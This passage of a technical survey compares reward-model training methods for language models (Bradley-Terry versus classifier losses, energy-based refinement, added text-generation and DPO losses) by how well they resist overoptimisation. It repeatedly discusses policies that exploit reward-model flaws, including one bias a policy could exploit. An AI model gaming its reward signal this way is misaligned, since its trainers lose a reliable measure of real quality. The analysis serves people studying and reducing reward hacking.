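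The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the paper, extends the comparison to two more datasets. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. At a fixed, fairly high noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

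This pattern seems odd because the simulated labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with b times the gold score as the true reward, so the Bradley-Terry loss was the right loss in every run. The ideal targets can't explain the difference either. When people choose by Luce's rule, a stronger response always wins more of its comparisons, so both targets rank the responses to a prompt in the same order and best-of-500 sampling would pick the same one. The classifier's lead must come from how well each loss estimates that order from limited, noisy data.

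That makes the result useful but narrow. It concerns ordinary estimation error, and the test would rarely detect rare errors. With 500 draws for each of 2,300 prompts, a response that q produces once in a million draws would appear about once in the whole test set. The paper also reports the gain at only one value of n, so it does not show whether the gold reward had already peaked and begun to fall. The gold model both made the labels and judged the results, so the only labelling errors were random.

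#### Comparisons across prompts

Neither loss requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also had the labeller compare randomly chosen prompt-response pairs. The classifier's ideal score then becomes log(p_+(x, y)/p_−(x, y)), which depends both on how often the prompt's answers are preferred overall and on how this answer compares with the prompt's other answers.

They argue theoretically that comparisons across prompts are easier to label correctly. If the true scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and b = 1, the labeller is right on 67.5% of same-prompt pairs. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the score gaps across prompts have twice the variance, and the labeller is right on 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs.

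Training on cross-prompt comparisons gave higher gold rewards than training on the same number of same-prompt ones. To find out why, the researchers scored ten responses per prompt with the gold model. When they paired the two middle responses, same-prompt training often produced reward models that achieved no improvement, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons mostly disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data often contrast responses that are too similar in quality.

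Two features of the simulation may make the method look better than it is. For a gap of a given size, the simulated labeller is as reliable across prompts as within a prompt, while the human annotators of Bansal and colleagues agreed less often across prompts. Also, if the gold model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models do, the overall level of its scores for each prompt is partly arbitrary, and some of the cross-prompt labels would reflect those levels instead of quality.

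### A distribution over scores

A method with "energy-based" in its name sounds like a joint generative model. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, model something else, namely which scores are plausible for a given response. They start from a finished reward model. For each response it supplies an embedding e, the list of numbers in its last layer, and a score r₀. They then train a small additional network f to represent

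p(r | e) = exp f(e, r) / Z(e).

Here Z(e) is an integral over a single number, r, so it avoids the difficulties of a sum over all possible texts. Adding any function of e to f leaves p(r | e) unchanged, so the model contains no information about how common a response is. It therefore cannot lower a response's score on the grounds that a policy would produce it too often.

To train the network, Lochab and Zhang first discard the comparisons that the original reward model gets wrong, about 25% of the data. For each remaining response, they add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to the original score and treat the result as a plausible score. They then draw 768 implausible scores from a wider distribution around the original score, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The network learns to pick out the plausible score by noise-contrastive estimation.

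To score a new response, the method searches for the r that maximises f(e, r), taking at most 50 steps. The search starts from r₀ if r₀ is between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random point in that range.

It is not obvious why this should help. The original score r₀ is a fixed linear function of the embedding e, so for a given e the plausible scores cluster around r₀. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would put its peak exactly at r₀ and return the original score. Any improvement has to come either from the network fitting the original scores imperfectly, which smooths them across similar embeddings, or from the filter, the only step that uses the human labels again.

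Smoothing can still correct large errors. One prompt in the paper asks for a speech arguing that one gender is superior to the other. The original model scored a refusal at 7.10 and the speech at 10.59. After refinement, the refusal scored 6.46 and the speech 0.49.

#### Results under reinforcement learning

For the main test, Lochab and Zhang used a reward model with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data and served as the gold model. They trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at several strengths of the KL penalty.

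At every penalty strength, the refined rewards led to a higher peak in the gold reward than the original model or an ensemble of three. The gold reward still fell eventually with every method, so refinement delayed reward hacking without preventing it. The advantage shrank at the strongest penalty, 0.1, which keeps any policy close to its starting point.

When the researchers repeated the experiment without the filter, gold rewards were lower at weak penalties and about the same at the strongest. Part of the benefit therefore comes from discarding the pairs that the original model misjudged.

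Accuracy improved most for weak reward models. The 44-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 46.0% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 55.1% to 56.2% on RewardBench, although it fell by almost 3 points on ordinary chat. A strong 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project improved by only 0.2 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks. Lochab and Zhang did not report a reinforcement learning test with the Skywork model, so the delay in reward hacking may not carry over to reward models that are already good.

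### Adding a text-generation loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, come closest to the joint objective, at least in their theory. They imagine training a reward model against an adversary, a policy that exploits it as well as the KL penalty allows:

minimise over r:  L_BT + γ · max over π of (E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ q)),

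where γ sets how much the adversary counts. For each prompt, the inner maximum is β log Z(x), as in the derivation of the optimal policy. Penalising the best exploit thus means penalising the partition function, which is also what the joint loss does.

Under further assumptions, Yang and colleagues turn this problem into a sum of three losses: the Bradley-Terry loss, a DPO loss, and the negative log-probability of the chosen response under the optimal policy. They call the last one the SFT term, after supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a language model to reproduce given texts. Inserting the formula for the optimal policy gives

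−log π_opt(y_c|x) = −r(x, y_c)/β + log Z(x) − log q(y_c|x).

The last part does not depend on r. At β = 1, the rest equals L_joint. According to the theory, one should therefore add the joint generative loss to the conditional one.

The implementation differs here because computing Z(x) is impractical. Yang and colleagues instead keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer. The output layer learns to generate text, the scoring layer learns the preferences, and the two share all the layers beneath them. The output layer's probabilities automatically add up to one, so Z(x) is no longer needed. But r no longer determines those probabilities. If the scoring layer overrates E, the text loss does not directly penalize the error and can change E's score only through the shared layers.

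#### Is the generative part what helps?

They tried three versions of the text loss. The SFT version raises the probability of the chosen response, so the network has to learn which responses people choose. The other two are the DPO loss and a variant that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. Both are conditional losses because they depend only on how the chosen response compares with the rejected one. Comparing the versions helps separate the effect of a generative loss from the effect of continuing to train the network as a language model.

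The table gives the accuracy of reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models were trained on data from Unified-Feedback, and the other two test sets come from sources not used in training.

| Training comparisons | Change to plain training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | None | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
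| 40,000 | DPO loss | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 40,000 | DPO loss without reference | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| 40,000 | SFT loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | None | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | DPO loss | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | DPO loss without reference | 73.9% | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | SFT loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

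With 40,000 comparisons, the generative version does best on both unfamiliar sets and beats the DPO loss by 7 points on HHH-Alignment, but the conditional loss without a reference recovers about three quarters of the gain there. With 400,000 comparisons, the three versions are within a point of one another. Most of the benefit seems to come from preserving the language model's internal representations, and any loss that uses the output layer does this.

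The researchers trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons and tested them under optimisation with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They report that the text loss reduced overoptimisation with both methods and helped when some labels were wrong.

#### A jointly trained reward inside the same network

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a joint generative objective if one defines the reward from the policy π as r = log(π/q). Then p_r equals π, Z equals 1, and L_joint reduces to −log π(y_c|x) plus a constant. The network of Yang and colleagues therefore contains two rewards, a conditional one in the scoring layer and a joint one in the output layer, although their formula for the SFT loss is slightly different. Their method uses the reward from the scoring layer.

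Optimising against both rewards would be an easy first comparison, though the joint reward would be at a disadvantage. With pairwise data, its ideal value never exceeds 0.69, while the log-probability of a text is a sum over all its tokens. In a 200-token answer, a consistent error of 0.01 per token adds up to 2, about three times the highest ideal value.

### Adding a policy loss

*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, a different group from RRM's) uses a similar architecture. Its reward model also keeps its output layer, and training adds a DPO loss on that layer to the Bradley-Terry loss. Both losses take the two responses as given, so the training is conditional throughout. The argument for adding the DPO loss is that it supervises the shared layers through the probability of every token, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss supervises them through a single number per response.

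Adding the policy loss made reward models more accurate on held-out comparisons. Averaged over the five training datasets, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.1% for a model based on Phi-2, from 67.1% to 71.8% for the base version of Mistral 7B, and from 73.2% to 76.5% for its instruction-tuned version.

On unfamiliar comparisons from RewardBench, the three models' average accuracy gains over plain training were 1.7, 6.8 and 7.8 points. The 1.7 is for Phi-2, for which the paper reports 8.35, the sum of the gains across the five training sets instead of their average. Nearly all of the instruction-tuned model's gain came from one training set, where accuracy rose by 33 points. With the other four, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +3.0 points.

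Liu and colleagues also used the log-ratio of an ordinary DPO policy as a reward. On familiar data, it did about as well as plain training, but its average accuracy on the RewardBench comparisons was between 42% and 54%, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the log-ratio favouring responses written in the policy's own style.

The combined model has a related weakness. It scored text from its own output layer higher than text of similar quality from a separately trained DPO policy. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two layers have learned the same preferences. This bias is also unrelated to quality, and a policy that starts from the same network could exploit it.

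### The four studies compared

| Study | What the training models | Test | Judge | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a response won, given that response | Best-of-500 sampling | The gold model that made the labels | None for the neural network; the tree version also changes the type of model |
| Lochab and Zhang | A score, given a response's embedding | PPO at several KL penalties | The 7-billion-parameter model that made the labels | Filtered data, added noise, an extra network, a restricted starting range |
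| Yang and colleagues | The choice, given both responses; in one version also the chosen text, given the prompt | Best-of-n sampling and PPO | A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same feedback collection | A second output layer that preserves the language model's representations |
| Liu and colleagues | The choice, given both responses, through two output layers | Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs | The labels in the test data | A second output layer and a reference model |

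The accuracy results in the last row are the weakest evidence about exploitation. Lian and colleagues trained two video reward models whose accuracy differed by less than a point, but training with one of them produced a clearly better generator.

### Regularisation or a model of the responses?

These gains may not depend on generative modelling. A sceptic could argue that plain Bradley-Terry training lets a network drift too far from its pretrained state and fit chance patterns in the data, so almost anything that restrains it will help. The energy-based method smooths existing scores. Text losses preserve the shared layers, and the conditional versions do nearly as well as the generative one. The attribute ratings of Zhang and colleagues also improved robustness, although predicting a rating doesn't involve modelling which responses occur. Where a method adds negative examples, as EPA does,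 the extra examples may matter more than the loss that uses them.

Regularisation is part of how a joint objective would work, so it is not a competing explanation. The term log Z(x) is a regulariser, and the adversarial argument of Yang and colleagues gives a reason to prefer it to a loss on a separate output layer. The log Z(x) term measures what the best exploit would gain, while the separate loss restrains the network regardless of which responses the scoring layer overrates.

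This reply is sound for the exact objective but weaker for the approximations that people can compute. Suppose a developer estimates Z from 16 draws, one of which is a flawed response with a score of 10, while the others score 0. The joint loss directs 99.9% of its downward push at the flawed response, and a simple penalty on the average squared score of the same draws directs all of its push there. Both penalize the flawed response only if it is among the draws. A fair comparison would therefore have to give the conditional model the same extra draws and a simple penalty on their scores, because otherwise a win for the joint model might only show that more negatives help.

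The classifier of Sun and colleagues is the only case that the sceptic's explanation does not cover. Their neural networks had the same inputs, architecture and comparisons, with no added penalty or extra negatives. They changed only the loss, from a conditional target to a density ratio, and the selected responses improved.

Hong, Lee and colleagues found the opposite. Adding the same two logistic terms to the Bradley-Terry loss made their reward models worse in all 16 comparisons. Label noise may explain the disagreement. Their experiments used a gold model and apparently no added noise, and Sun and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry loss does better when labels are nearly clean. Human labels are rarely that clean, as the disagreements between labellers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project showed.
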